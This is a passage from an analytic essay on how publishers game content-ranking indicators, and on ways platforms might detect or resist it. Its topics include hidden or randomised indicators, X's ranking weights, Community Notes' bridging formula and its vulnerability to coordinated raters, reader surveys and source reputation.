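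The method needs comparison data from a setting where nobody has a reason to cheat. In the insurance study, these were claims covered by the government's own plan. For a ranking, they could be data from before the ranking launched. The method also assumes that no unmeasured difference between patients affects both their diagnoses and their deaths. Its estimates become very imprecise when the link to a later outcome is weak, so it is unsuitable for some constructs. In the largest feed experiment, for example, re-ranking changed readers' polarisation far too little to reveal which posts had false markers.

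Finally, it detects false reports, but a citation added as padding may be real. To catch padding, the platform has to treat a citation as a claim that the author checked the fact, then test whether articles with citations are still more accurate than those without.

### Compare with an indicator that was never rewarded

A platform could choose an indicator before launch and keep it out of the ranking. If it promotes articles for trustworthiness, for example, it might have fact-checkers regularly check a random sample of claims. Suppose that, before launch, the share of correct claims was 6 percentage points higher in articles that scored 10 points higher for trustworthiness. If the average score then rises by 10 points but the share of correct claims rises by only 1 percentage point, much of the increase in the score is probably inflation.

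The 6 points are only a rough guide because, as the readability experiments showed, a relationship found in existing texts may not hold when people change them. The platform also needs a comparison group of producers whose ranking doesn't depend on the score, since a war or an election could make claims harder to verify for everyone.

This test misses gaming if the same markers influence both indicators, which could easily happen if one language model scores both. It can also make genuine improvement look like gaming. A columnist who starts describing opponents' arguments fairly has become more respectful, but an unrewarded indicator such as factual accuracy may not change.

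The Medicare study suggests a further precaution. The platform can run its detection method on a marker that has never brought anyone more reach. If the method finds gaming there too, it is probably wrong.

### Re-code a sample by hand

People can also rate posts from before and after launch without knowing the model's scores or, as far as possible, the dates. Suppose the model gives posts from both periods an AAPA total of 10. If human coders give the earlier posts an average of 10 and the later ones an average of 13, the model has begun to underestimate hostility. If coders' ratings typically vary by about 3 points around their average, rating about 140 posts from each period would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a change of 1 point.

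Researchers call a measure invariant if the same score means the same thing across groups or periods. Studies routinely use the corporate word-count index to compare companies, industries and years, but it turned out not to be fully invariant. *The Proxy Presumption* (2026) proposes a procedure for checking whether differences in a text-based score come from the construct rather than from topic, style or length. A platform would have to repeat such checks after launch, because producers may change all three.

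Re-coding doesn't reveal gaming that exploits gaps in the model's coding scheme if the coders use the same scheme. Jia's coders did, so they would also give a low total to a calm call to ignore a court. Some raters should therefore work from the definition of the construct without seeing the codebook.

Checking only the posts that the ranking promoted would produce false accusations of gaming. If half of the variation in scores is random error, posts that score 10 points above average will typically be only 5 points better than average. To coders, their scores would then look inflated by 5 points even if no producer had changed anything. To correct for this, the platform has to compare them with pre-launch posts that would have ranked equally high.

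### Check whether readers still respond

If the aim is to change readers' attitudes, the platform can repeat the original feed experiment after launch. A smaller effect might mean that producers have learned to hide their hostility, or that they have become less hostile, so there are fewer hostile posts to move down. If a feed used to contain ten hostile posts a day and now contains two, moving them all down will help readers less than it did before.

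To separate these explanations, researchers can show new readers equally scored posts from before and after launch, as in the proposed experiment on producers.

This test can miss gaming when readers are pleased or persuaded by something false. A polite article that invents a quotation might leave them feeling warmer towards the other party. The test can also mistake a journalist's accurate report of a scandal for gaming, because readers may have good reason to feel colder towards the party involved. Comparing posts about the same events and having people judge whether the claims are true would help.

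### Accusing individual producers

Evidence that a score has become inflated across a platform doesn't show who inflated it. Suppose 50 of 1,000 publishers are gaming the score, and a test catches 80 percent of them but also wrongly flags 5 percent of the others. It flags 40 publishers who are gaming the score and about 48 who aren't, so more than half of its flags are wrong.

Visible tricks are also weak evidence of low quality. In the model by Immorlica and colleagues, higher-quality content tended to involve more gaming, so a platform that penalised every article with a clickbait headline or an unnecessary citation could penalise some of the best work most.

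Mistakes will also hurt some producers more than others. Chang and colleagues warn that people could use accusations of gaming to harm others, and that not everyone has the means to answer them. A national newspaper can respond with its lawyers and its reporters' notes, while a volunteer who runs a neighbourhood site may lose her readers. Chang and colleagues recommend a trial period in which investigators can see the method's results but nobody acts on them. A platform could then investigate a random sample of publishers, including some the method hadn't flagged, to find out how often the method was wrong before any publisher lost reach.

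## Does it help to hide, randomise or rotate the indicators?

Producers can add a marker on purpose only if they know or can guess that it counts. A platform can try to keep them from working this out by hiding its indicators, checking a random few from a published list, or replacing indicators before producers learn them. These methods fail for different reasons.

### When producers guess the rule wrong

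In the earlier example with source links, a bar of 25 let in all ten careful producers and kept out all ten careless ones. Promotion was worth 10, each extra link cost 2, and everyone knew the bar. Suppose the platform keeps the bar at 25 but stops publishing it:

| What producers believe the bar is | Careful producers promoted | Careless producers promoted | Links that careful producers add |
|---|---|---|---|
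| 25 (correct) | 10 | 0 | 15 |
| 23 | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| 28 | 7 | 0 | 15 |

If producers guess that the threshold is 23 links when it is actually 25, the five careful ones who start with 20 to 24 links all stop below it. If they guess 28, the three who start with 20 to 22 links give up, although they could have reached 25, and others add links they don't need.

*Strategic Classification in the Dark* calls the resulting rise in the error rate the "price of opacity". In the table, the rise is 25 percentage points for a guess of 23 and 15 points for a guess of 28. The paper proves that hiding the rule can change a result only from acceptance to rejection. Some of those rejections are correct, so secrecy can also improve accuracy. But it can't correct more mistakes than the public rule makes, so if it changes more than twice that many results, it must cause more mistakes than it corrects.

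The paper tested the effect of hiding a lender's rule, using 20,222 loan applications from Prosper, a website where people lend to each other. The rule was designed to account for gaming, and simulated applicants had to infer it from other people's results. Hiding it lowered accuracy by about 9 percentage points when applicants had seen few examples, and by about 4 points when each had seen 4,096. With the fewest examples, about half of the deserving applicants were refused loans they would have got under a published rule.

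The paper also used Prosper's social network to work out what applicants could have learned from people they knew. One applicant deserved a loan and would have got it if she had left her application unchanged. But nearly all of her contacts had been refused, so she misjudged the rule and made a change that lost her the loan. A blogger who knows no other bloggers is in a similar position, while a search consultant can compare hundreds of sites.

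These results apply to a platform that raises its bar to account for gaming by producers who know it, and then hides it. In the best case for secrecy, a platform would leave the bar at 20 and hide it so well that nobody reacted, which would separate the two groups perfectly. That level of secrecy is hard to sustain. When the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA kept its formula secret, volunteers pooled their own data to work it out. Posts are easier to study than credit files because anyone can see which ones do well.

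### Not knowing which quality will count

Secrecy can also stop producers from concentrating on whatever is easiest to improve. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) describes how American law schools responded to the published formula behind the *U.S. News* rankings. Some cut their full-time intake to raise its median test scores, or created jobs for their own graduates to improve employment figures. The magazine later signalled that it would reveal less about its method.

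In the model, a worker divides effort between two tasks. The employer wants both done, but only the worker knows which is easier for them. The employer announces two payment formulas, each favouring a different task, and picks one at random. The worker must decide how to divide their effort without knowing which formula will apply.

Suppose a publisher has ten hours for an article. An hour of checking sources earns 1.1 points, and an hour of presenting opponents' views fairly earns 1. If both always count, the publisher spends all ten hours on sources. Now suppose the platform tosses a coin to choose which of the two counts, and doubles the points for that one. A publisher that cares only about its average score still spends all ten hours on sources.

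A publisher that fears a bad result will hedge by splitting its time between sources and fairness. If four times the points are worth only twice as much to it, its best choice is 5.2 hours on sources and 4.8 on fairness. Readers get both qualities, but the platform would have to offer about 5 percent more points to make up for the risk the publisher dislikes.

Ederer and colleagues prove that a published formula is better if workers have no private knowledge of which task is easier, if they aren't risk-averse enough, or if the employer has little need for balance. The second condition is a problem for feeds because an influence operation with hundreds of disposable accounts can lose on some and win on others, so it has little reason to hedge. A local newspaper with one website has far more to lose if the secret weights turn out to be unfavourable. Secret weights may therefore change the behaviour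 of honest publishers more than that of the operators the platform is worried about.

Both tasks in the model are also worth doing. If a publisher can fake careful sourcing and fairness, it can hedge by faking both.

### What X hid, and what creators made of it

X, formerly Twitter, published its ranking weights, hid them, then published them again. In 2023 it released part of its ranking code and the weight it gave each kind of engagement. Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute noted that people could use such information to game the ranking. Some of them would have used the wrong weight for replies, because published accounts differed. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics reported that a reply was worth 27 retweets and a like half a retweet. According to Bekavac and Mayer (2026), who audited X's code, a reply was worth 27 likes, which is half NYU's figure.

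X published the code for a new system in January 2026 but left out the weights "for security reasons", according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). Creators explained the code to each other anyway. One post, viewed more than 350,000 times, said that X would reward people who "conversate". Others recommended video or keeping to one subject. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Engadget that "they can't possibly draw those conclusions from what was released".

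Marketers received equally precise advice. PPC Land (2026) passed on claims that how well a post does depends on its first half hour, and that paying accounts can score up to 100 while others stop at 55. It also acknowledged that X had hidden the weights. Producers still adapted when the weights were hidden, but many had to rely on guesses.

Antipov (2026) reports in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* that X published its working weights after all on August 13, 2026. According to the headline, copying a post's link counts 40 times as much as liking it. The same day, the creator Malk told readers in the thread *Elon just dropped the ENTIRE X algorithm* that people who still aimed for likes were "invisible".

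This advice is based on a misreading of a real number. X applies the weights to predicted probabilities of engagement, according to xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm*, the overview that accompanies the code. Suppose a reader has a 2 percent chance of liking a post and a 0.01 percent chance of copying its link. With weights of 1 for a like and 40 for a copied link, the like adds 0.02 × 1 = 0.02 to the score, five times as much as the copied link, which adds 0.0001 × 40 = 0.004.

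Researchers could use X's reversal to test whether secrecy had limited gaming. They could count how often posts asked readers to copy the link in the months before and after August 13, and compare this with requests for an action whose weight was already widely known. A sharp rise in copy-link requests relative to the others would suggest that hiding the weight had discouraged them.

### Does X score tone or quality?

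X's overview describes a ranking based on predicted engagement, with no score for civility or respect. Such a ranking can still favour a particular tone. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* (2026) argues that a model trained on likes, replies and reposts learns that anger keeps people on the platform.

X's code provides for judgements about quality. Bekavac and Mayer examined the version that X released in September 2025, tracing each visible decision to the code or service that produced it. They found 13 points where running code depended on something missing from the release. One missing component was the layer that lets Grok, the language model made by X's sister company xAI, attach 13 kinds of annotation to a post, including "low quality", a "slop score" and a "sunny score".

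The annotations can feed four filters, the ranking model and a later adjustment to the score. The layer is off by default in the released code, but X may use a different setting in production. Outsiders can see only where the code receives Grok's output, because X didn't release the prompts, the model or any definition of "slop".

A "sunny score" might measure cheerfulness, but a name is poor evidence of what a score measures. Bekavac and Mayer point out, for example, that the "safety blocklist" of Meta's personal agent, Muse, includes the websites of the *New York Times*, the BBC and the Associated Press. Their audit doesn't cover the separate code that X published in 2026. *The Public Code Behind xAI's "For You" Feed*, a developer's reading of that code, describes judgements about posts and scores for replies. X therefore appears able to score quality, but its published material doesn't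 establish what it means by quality or that it ranks posts by tone.

An undefined score is a problem even if nobody games it. A writer whose post gets a "low quality" label can't tell what to fix, and researchers can't check the score's construct validity without knowing which construct it is supposed to measure.

### Checking one indicator in ten

Random checks can deter faking even when the list of indicators is public. Suppose a platform publishes ten indicators of trustworthiness and checks each article for one of them, drawn at random. Passing earns the producer $10, and faking one indicator costs $2. A fake helps only if the platform checks that indicator, so its expected gain is $10 × 1/10 = $1, which is less than it costs, and nobody fakes. If the platform always checked the same indicator, faking it would earn $10 at a cost of $2.

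If AI lowers the cost of a fake to 0.5, each one is worth more than it costs. Producers then fake all ten, spending 5 to be sure of gaining 10. The platform could respond by lengthening the list:

| Cost of faking one indicator | Indicators needed to make faking unprofitable |
|---|---|
| 2 | More than 5 |
| 1 | More than 10 |
| 0.5 | More than 20 |
| 0.1 | More than 100 |

Another condition for these methods to work is that producers have to fake each indicator separately. If a single instruction to a language model adds sources, a biography and a courteous tone, those three indicators offer no more protection than one.

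Checking more indicators per article wouldn't stop a producer who has faked them all, and it can even encourage faking. Suppose passing earns 10, each fake costs 2, and an article already has six of the ten indicators. If the platform requires all ten, the producer can spend 8 to fake the missing four and earn 10. If the platform checks one indicator at random, the article already has a 60 percent chance of passing, and each fake would add only 1 to the expected reward, which is less than it costs.

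*The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) develops the general idea of randomising the rule. The platform publishes a probability of promotion for each level of a feature instead of a yes-or-no rule. Producers have no reason to fake a higher level if the increase in their expected reward never outweighs the effort and expense of faking it.

In one example, half of the people deserve acceptance and half don't, and the undeserving can imitate the deserving with effort equal to half the value of being accepted. Under any fixed rule, the two groups either look the same or get the same result, so the rule is right only half the time. A randomised rule accepts everyone who looks deserving and gives everyone else a 50 percent chance. Imitation would raise an undeserving person's chance from 50 to 100 percent, but that gain only equals the effort, so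 nobody imitates. The randomised rule is therefore right about all of the first group and half of the second, or 75 percent of people overall.

The same reasoning gives the accuracy for any other cost. If imitation costs a share *c* of the prize, the platform has to accept undeserving people with probability 1 − *c*, which makes its accuracy

(1 + *c*) / 2

Accuracy is 55 percent when *c* is 0.1, and falls to 50 percent, no better than chance, when imitation takes no effort. Randomising therefore helps least when markers are easiest to imitate.

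Braverman and Garg also prove a wider result for a single feature, under some conditions on how much effort it takes to change that feature. They judge a rule by its accuracy minus the effort deserving people spend on looking deserving, and show that there is always a best rule by this standard that gives nobody a reason to change. Their proof doesn't cover a ranker that reads whole texts.

A platform using such a rule also has a reason to break it. Once nobody fakes, the platform can see which producers are careful and could raise its accuracy by promoting only those. Producers who expect this will start faking again. Braverman and Garg prove that any randomised rule more accurate than the best fixed rule is unstable unless the platform commits to it. The platform could make its commitment believable by having an outside auditor supervise the random draws and by publishing the draws afterwards.

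The platform could also collect less precise information, since it can't break its promise by using details it doesn't have. In some of Braverman and Garg's examples, adding noise to the feature made decisions more accurate, and also fairer between groups that differ in how easily they can fake it. Noise doesn't always help, and it can be hard to explain to a careful author whose article ranked lower by chance. Some laws also require the same decision for applicants with identical features, which would rule out random acceptance.

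Randomness deters faking only if it reduces what a producer can expect to gain from a marker. Bekavac and Mayer found an optional setting in X's 2025 code that multiplies ranking weights by a random amount, which changes with each user and day. It is off by default. If X turned it on, a post shown to 100,000 people would be ranked with thousands of different sets of weights. The differences would mostly average out, so a producer would still gain about as much from provoking replies.

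### How fast would indicators have to change?

The case for rotating indicators is old. Ederer and colleagues quote Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that people preparing for civil service tests would study every part of a subject if they couldn't know which part the test would cover. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood made a similar argument in 2004 about English hospitals that were gaming published performance targets.

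An unseen exam works because the examiners want students to learn the whole syllabus. Hiding the indicators of trustworthiness could similarly lead producers to prepare for all of them, which might make an article more trustworthy if the indicators included correct figures and fair quotations. But if they were only links, biographies and polite phrases, a producer could prepare for them all without checking any facts.

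The benefit of rotation also depends on how quickly producers learn each indicator. Suppose an indicator is informative until producers learn it and useless afterwards. If they take six weeks to learn it and the platform replaces it every twelve weeks, it works half the time. If language models cut the learning time to one week, it works only a twelfth of the time, and the platform would have to replace it every two weeks for it to work half the time again.

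Changing the indicator every two weeks would require 26 new indicators a year, each of which would need testing. Jia's team had two people rate 405 posts to develop and test one measure. Old indicators would also be hard to reuse. A site that added author biographies when they counted towards ranking will probably leave them up, so biographies would be useless as an indicator the second time.

Changing the indicators often makes it harder to tell whether content is improving. Suppose a platform's posts score 60 on average in March. The platform then replaces its indicators, and April's posts average 66. When it rescores the March posts with the new indicators, they average 64. Four of the six extra points come from the change of indicators, and two from differences between the posts.

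School testing programmes face the same difficulty when they write new questions. They often repeat some old questions to tell whether scores rose because the test was easier or because the pupils were more able, but teachers may learn the repeated questions and teach to them. The comparison is easier for platforms, because they can rescore last year's posts with the new indicators, whereas a school can't test last year's pupils as they were then. But platforms have to compare the old and new posts before producers learn the new indicators, or the newer posts will have an unfair advantage.

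Platforms often change the weights on their indicators but keep the indicators themselves. If replies count for less this month but still count, a producer who provokes them loses some reach but doesn't have to learn anything new. Musk said in 2023 that X's algorithm would change every 24 to 48 hours, but Bekavac and Mayer found that the public code they studied had received only two substantive updates since its first release that year. In January 2026 Musk promised a new release every four weeks. That July, Hutchinson (2026) wrote in *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase* that X's earlier offers of transparency had fallen short. Without regular updates, published rules can mislead the producers who rely on them.

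### What should producers be told?

When a publisher's reach suddenly halves, the cause may be worse articles, a mistake in the ranking or a new indicator. If the indicators are secret, the publisher can't tell which, and it can't challenge a mistake.

In the European Union, a platform can't keep everything secret. As Bekavac and Mayer explain, Article 27 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms to describe the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language in their terms and conditions. Services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess the risks their systems create and offer at least one feed that doesn't rely on profiling. Regulators can make these services explain how their systems work, and approved researchers can request non-public data. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for breaches that included restricting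 researchers' access to data, although the decision didn't concern ranking.

The Act doesn't mention source code. A platform that ranked mainly by partisan animosity would probably have to say so, but it is less clear whether it would have to publish the eight questions behind the score. The strongest argument against publishing them is that coordinated operators could use exact rules and thresholds to avoid detection. Bekavac and Mayer accept this as a reason for some omissions, but note that outsiders can't judge whether a particular omission is justified.

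Giving auditors access that producers don't have could help. For a language-model ranker, auditors would need both the prompt and the label the platform stored when it ranked the post, because the model may label the same post differently when they run it again.

Producers could learn how a system treats their posts without knowing its full rule. Alongside its August release, X announced a tool that shows people which labels on their accounts or posts might limit their visibility. According to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, users who have posted at least ten times in the past month can download a file of totals showing whether X applied any labels in that time. A careful writer could learn from this that something was wrong, but not necessarily which sentence caused it.

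People trying to game the ranking can learn from the same file. An operator with one account could test only one change a month, but an operator with 200 accounts could test 200 at once and copy whatever avoided a label. Faster and more specific explanations would help honest publishers more, but they would also speed up those tests. The platform could give detailed explanations only to established accounts, but new publishers would then know least about why few people see their work.

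A random check avoids some of this conflict. The platform can publish all ten indicators, the odds of checking each one and, afterwards, which one it checked. A producer that fails then knows what was missing. The check for the next article is drawn independently, so knowing the last one doesn't help anyone cheat. Publishing all this does the platform little harm as long as a fake costs more than its expected return. But with ten indicators, a prize of 10 and fakes at 0.5 each, faking is profitable, and the published list shows producers everything they need to fake.

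## Does it help to combine indicators or look beyond the text?

Adding indicators makes a ranking harder to game when each takes a different kind of work to fake, or when some come from readers or the source's past, so the author can't supply them.

### Indicators that fail in different ways

In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell, of Campbell's law, and Donald Fiske proposed a way to check whether measures are distinct. Researchers measure several traits, each by several methods, and compare the correlations. Scores for the same trait should correlate across methods, and more strongly than one method's scores for two different traits. If they don't, the scores may reflect the method more than the trait.

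Suppose a language model and a panel of readers both score the same comments for respect and reasoning:

| Scores compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Respect: model with readers | 0.30 |
| Reasoning: model with readers | 0.35 |
| Model: respect with reasoning | 0.80 |

The model's two scores agree with each other far more than either agrees with the readers, so both may reflect something else, such as length. If so, a producer could raise both just by padding a comment, even though the platform treats them as separate indicators.

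Jia's team had a similar problem, because "emotion or exaggeration" appeared in all eight of their prompts. Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Alexandria*, tried to remove such overlaps from a much longer list. They had a language model label posts for 111 values, such as compassion, and merged any pair whose labels correlated at 0.6 or more, which left 78. But since one model assigned all the labels, a high correlation could mean that two values overlap or that the model uses the same cues for both. Separating these explanations with Campbell and Fiske's method would require a second set of labels, for instance from people.

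### Average or minimum?

Even with distinct indicators, a platform has to decide how to combine them. Here are three posts, each with four scores out of 10:

| Post | Scores | Average | Lowest | Second lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamed | 10, 10, 10, 0 | 7.5 | 0 | 10 |
| Honest | 7, 7, 7, 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Honest, with one measurement error | 7, 7, 7, 0 | 5.25 | 0 | 7 |

Ranking by the average score puts the gamed post first, because a producer can put all the effort into the markers that are easiest to fake. Ranking by the minimum puts the honest post first, because a producer would have to fake the hardest marker too in order to score well. But the minimum also gives the honest post with an error the same score as the gamed one. Ranking by the second-lowest score keeps the error from counting against the honest post, but it also ignores the gamed post's zero.

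The gamed post scores at least as high as the third post on every indicator, so no sensible formula can rank the third post above it. The platform has to measure again. If each reading has an independent 5 percent chance of producing a false zero, 19 percent of honest posts will get at least one false zero across four indicators, and 40 percent will across ten. Repeating every zero reading lowers the four-indicator rate to about 1 percent, but only if the two readings' errors are independent, which they probably won't be if the platform asks the same model the same question.

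### Asking readers

Clicks are a poor guide to what readers think, and a platform can learn more by asking them directly. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) found that Twitter's engagement-based ranking amplified emotional, hostile posts that users said made them feel worse.

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, five of which already used surveys about individual posts. The platform asks a small random sample of viewers a question such as "Is this post worth your time?", so the post's author can't choose who answers. Reporting and blocking buttons are easier to manipulate because anyone can press them, and some people do so to reduce the reach of posts they oppose.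 Some platforms limit how much reports and blocks count.

If one viewer in a hundred answers the survey, collecting 50 answers takes 5,000 views, which many posts never get. Platforms therefore train a model to predict the answers and rank posts by its predictions. One platform said such predictions typically correlated at about 0.2 with the real answers.

A model that predicts readers' survey answers has the same problem as text scores if it relies on a post's wording. But a platform that keeps surveying readers of the posts it promotes can at least notice when the predictions stop matching the answers.

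In a 15-day test at Facebook in 2020, adding predicted "worth your time" answers to the ranking of political posts reduced views of misinformation by 12 percent, but producers had little time to adapt. Results also depend on how the question is worded. Workshop participants had found that people answer differently when asked whether a post makes them angry than when asked whether it would make people angry.

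Ranking by quality can also reduce activity on a platform at first. When Facebook removed most quality signals from the feeds of a random group of users, the group was about 0.4 percent more active than other users after a month, but less active after two years. Former Meta employee Ravi Iyer told Hendrix (*Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*, 2024) that it is hard to persuade people to accept worse numbers now for a benefit that takes two years to appear.

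### Approval from people who usually disagree

Partisans may find an attack on their opponents worth their time. A platform can guard against promoting such attacks by requiring approval from people who usually disagree with each other, as X does in Community Notes. Volunteers write short notes correcting or adding context to misleading posts, other volunteers rate them, and X displays the notes that pass. A feed could apply the same method to posts.

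X's core formula uses past ratings to place each rater on a line that usually corresponds to political leaning. It then models each rating of a note, where 1 means helpful, 0.5 somewhat helpful and 0 not helpful, as

rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the overall tendency to rate notes as helpful, i_u is the rater's generosity, f_u is the rater's position on the line and f_n is the note's slant. The remaining term, i_n, is the helpfulness that the other terms don't explain. A note appears only if its i_n is at least 0.40, its slant is between −0.5 and 0.5, and it passes several other checks.

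Suppose 90 raters at position 0.5 all call a note helpful, and 10 raters at −0.5 all call it unhelpful. The note has 90 percent approval, but a slant of 1 explains the whole pattern. With μ at 0.17 and raters of average generosity, i_n is only 0.33. It would also be 0.33 with 50 raters on each side, so recruiting more supporters from one side does not raise i_n.

This calculation leaves out a correction for notes with few ratings. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, shows that the correction works like adding about nine ratings that contribute no helpfulness. After allowing for generosity and slant, a note with nine real ratings needs an average of 0.80 to pass, while one with 36 needs 0.50. The correction makes it harder for a few accomplices to push a note through, but it also delays good notes. Laprevotte found that about a third of the notes held back only by the helpfulness threshold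 would pass with enough further ratings like those they already had.

X publishes about 9 percent of proposed notes, on average 26 hours after the post. According to research cited in *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a note cuts reposts by about half if it appears within 12 hours, but by less than 10 percent if it appears after 48 hours.

Many false posts never get a visible note. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reports that, by NewsGuard's count, Community Notes on X failed to flag 93.1 percent of false claims about the US midterms. Mantzarlis (2026) reports in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* that on Instagram, which has a similar system, notes covered 3 percent of the false posts that one fact-checking site had debunked. AI already writes many notes, but people still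 have to rate them, so writing more won't solve this by itself. DiResta (2026) says in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that X itself runs the six AI writers that dominate the programme.

### Can coordinated raters fake agreement?

In *Gaming Consensus*, Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) tested the core formula on X's historical data and found that fewer than ten coordinated ratings could lift up to 10.7 percent of notes with below-median scores over the threshold. They put the cost at about $30 a note, nearly all of it for accounts with verified phone numbers. A real attack would probably cost more, because the simulation left out X's other safeguards and the extra ratings a note attracts once people can see it. Four of the paper's seven authors work on Community Notes.

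X has since added a defence that Selvam and colleagues proposed. It calculates a separate score from ratings it has solicited, and holds a note back if that score differs too much from the one based on everyone's ratings. Attackers can't control which of their accounts X will ask. If X sampled 1 percent of raters, attackers would need a hundred times as many accounts, raising the cost to about $3,000 a note. The Social Design Agency's $338,000 Facebook advertising budget would still cover about 110 notes at that price. Reusing accounts would lower the cost per note but make the accounts easier to detect.

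Coordinated raters can also suppress helpful notes. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran X's published code on simulated ratings. When 5 to 20 percent of raters worked together, depending on how polarised the other raters were, they could suppress at least 90 percent of the helpful notes they targeted. X's code removes raters who often disagree with the final decisions, but a large enough group changes those decisions, so its members aren't removed. On X, 5 percent of all raters would be nearly 58,000 accounts. A smaller group might succeed on a topic that few other people rate.

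Agreement can also break down without any conspiracy. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) found that 30.2 percent of displayed notes later lost their helpful status. After a note was displayed, raters who shared its author's viewpoint became more supportive, while those with opposing views became more negative. The ratings don't show whether these critics honestly disagreed or just wanted the note taken down.

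Rewarding raters for accuracy can make them less independent. In September 2022 X began giving raters credit for agreeing with the eventual decision on a note, and people had to earn enough credit before they could write notes themselves. Alimohammadi and colleagues found that the share of raters on the minority side then fell from 41.6 to 36.2 percent, and those who remained moved closer to the centre. Among 1,202 people who rated notes both before and after the change, viewpoint became a weaker predictor of ratings.

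That could mean raters had become less partisan or were guessing what the majority would say. Elon Musk also bought Twitter that October, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of the new rule. If raters were conforming, Campbell's law would apply to them as well as to producers. Alimohammadi and colleagues propose giving more weight to raters whose ratings are predictable given their usual viewpoint and generosity, even if they often disagree with the majority. This would protect consistent dissenters, but it could also give more weight to a disciplined group of fake accounts, whose ratings could be very consistent.

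### Learning from earlier decisions

Laprevotte proposes a rule for Community Notes that falls between an average and a minimum. It uses four measures from each political side: the strength of support, the strength of opposition, the number of raters and the number of raters far from the centre. To pass, a new note must do at least as well on all eight measures as each of several notes that X has already published. It must also have a minimum amount of support and still pass after one more strongly negative rating, and no rejected note may match or beat it on all eight measures.

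Strength on one measure can't make up for a weakness on another unless X has previously accepted notes with the same weakness. In the earlier example, this rule would reject the gamed post unless the platform had already accepted several posts that scored zero on the same indicator.

In a replay of 857,256 notes, the rule accepted 75.4 percent of those X had published, a median of 0.9 hours earlier than X did. It also accepted 35,945 that X hadn't published. Sampled raters found these about as helpful as the notes that only X's system had published. But a platform using such a rule would have to remove bad precedents. Laprevotte proves that adding an accepted note can never make the rule stricter, so each successful fake could make it easier for the next one to be accepted.

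### The reputation of a source

Rating sources takes far fewer judgments than rating every post. But a policy of favouring publications that users trust, like Facebook's in 2018, could give partisans a reason to overstate their trust in sites on their own side.

Epstein, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Will the crowd game the algorithm?*, tested this with 984 Americans. Each person rated ten mainstream news sites, ten highly partisan ones and ten that published mostly false stories. Half of them read that the researchers would share the overall results with Facebook, so that trusted sites could reach more people.

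Democrats' and Republicans' ratings moved slightly further apart in the group that knew this, but the crowd's judgement was no worse. With both parties weighted equally, its ratings correlated at 0.877 with those of professional fact-checkers, compared with 0.868 in the other group. If Democrats raise a left-leaning site from 3 to 3.5 and Republicans lower it from 3 to 2.5, the average is still 3. If only Democrats exaggerate, the average rises to 3.25.

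The result is encouraging for surveys of ordinary users. It is weaker evidence about organised groups, which Epstein and colleagues expect to have trouble getting enough of their members invited. The participants also had only one chance to influence the ranking, and none owned a site whose income depended on it.

Participants recognised only about 30 percent of the sites and overwhelmingly distrusted the rest, so newcomers fared badly. Excluding people who don't know a site would create a different bias, because those who visit a false news site are more likely to believe it. Epstein and colleagues suggest showing raters sample articles first, or having them judge articles without seeing the source and then averaging the ratings for each site.

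A platform can also look at a source's history. Cunningham and colleagues list signals that Facebook has used, including how much traffic a site gets from elsewhere and how central it is in the web's network of links. An author can't add these to an article, but can buy or rent a site that already has them. An account's following can also mislead. In 2019 Facebook found that people outside the United States, mainly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran many of the most popular pages for African American, Christian and Native American audiences. They had built their followings largely by reposting other people's popular content.

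A record of accurate posts would be harder to build that way. Suppose such a record is worth $1,000 a year to its owner, and publishing one false story would bring in $500 but ruin the record, which would take two years to rebuild. An owner who plans to keep the account would lose far more than the story earns, but an influence operation that needs the account only until next week's election would not.

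### When readers choose the values

Platforms could also give readers more control over the ranking. Alexandria is a browser extension that lets people choose which of the library's 78 values to promote or demote in their X feeds. In tests on 12 of the values, its language model agreed with people 81 percent of the time about whether a post expressed a value. In an experiment with 257 people, Kolluri and colleagues found that the full library let participants express what they wanted more precisely than a shorter list did.

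Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, ranked X feeds by 19 values from Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values, including achievement and caring. The resulting order was almost unrelated to X's own, with an average Kendall's tau of 0.06 across 188 feeds, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship. Participants could tell which feed followed their values, but this became harder when they had adjusted several values at once.

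Although producers no longer have a single score to aim for, some markers could still raise a post in many of the different rankings. Suppose ten equal groups of readers each promote a different value, and the model treats a warm tone as a sign of six of those values. A marker of only one value lifts a post in a tenth of feeds, while a warm tone lifts it in six-tenths. If three of the other groups demote values that the tone also signals, producers gain less from it, but still more than from the narrower marker. Merging closely related values doesn't remove this incentive, because Alexandria keeps two values separate even if their labels correlate at 0.5.

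Most people may never choose any values. Cunningham and colleagues report that at most a few percent of users on most platforms use the ranking controls, although prompts and better design increased use up to tenfold on one platform. If 3 percent of readers choose their own values, producers will still write for the default feed that the other 97 percent see.

### Comparing the options

Apart from the figures for X, these comparisons are rough judgements:

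| Indicator | Cost to fake | Cost to run | Delay | Harm to newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several text scores from one model | Very low, since one rewrite may raise them all | Low | Almost none | Low, unless the model dislikes their style |
| Surveys of randomly chosen readers | High for real answers, lower for predicted ones | Moderate | Hours or days for real answers | Moderate, since posts with few views get few answers |
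| Approval across viewpoints | About $30 a note under X's core formula, much more if X chooses the raters | High, since it needs many active raters | About a day on X | Moderate, since little-known work attracts few ratings |
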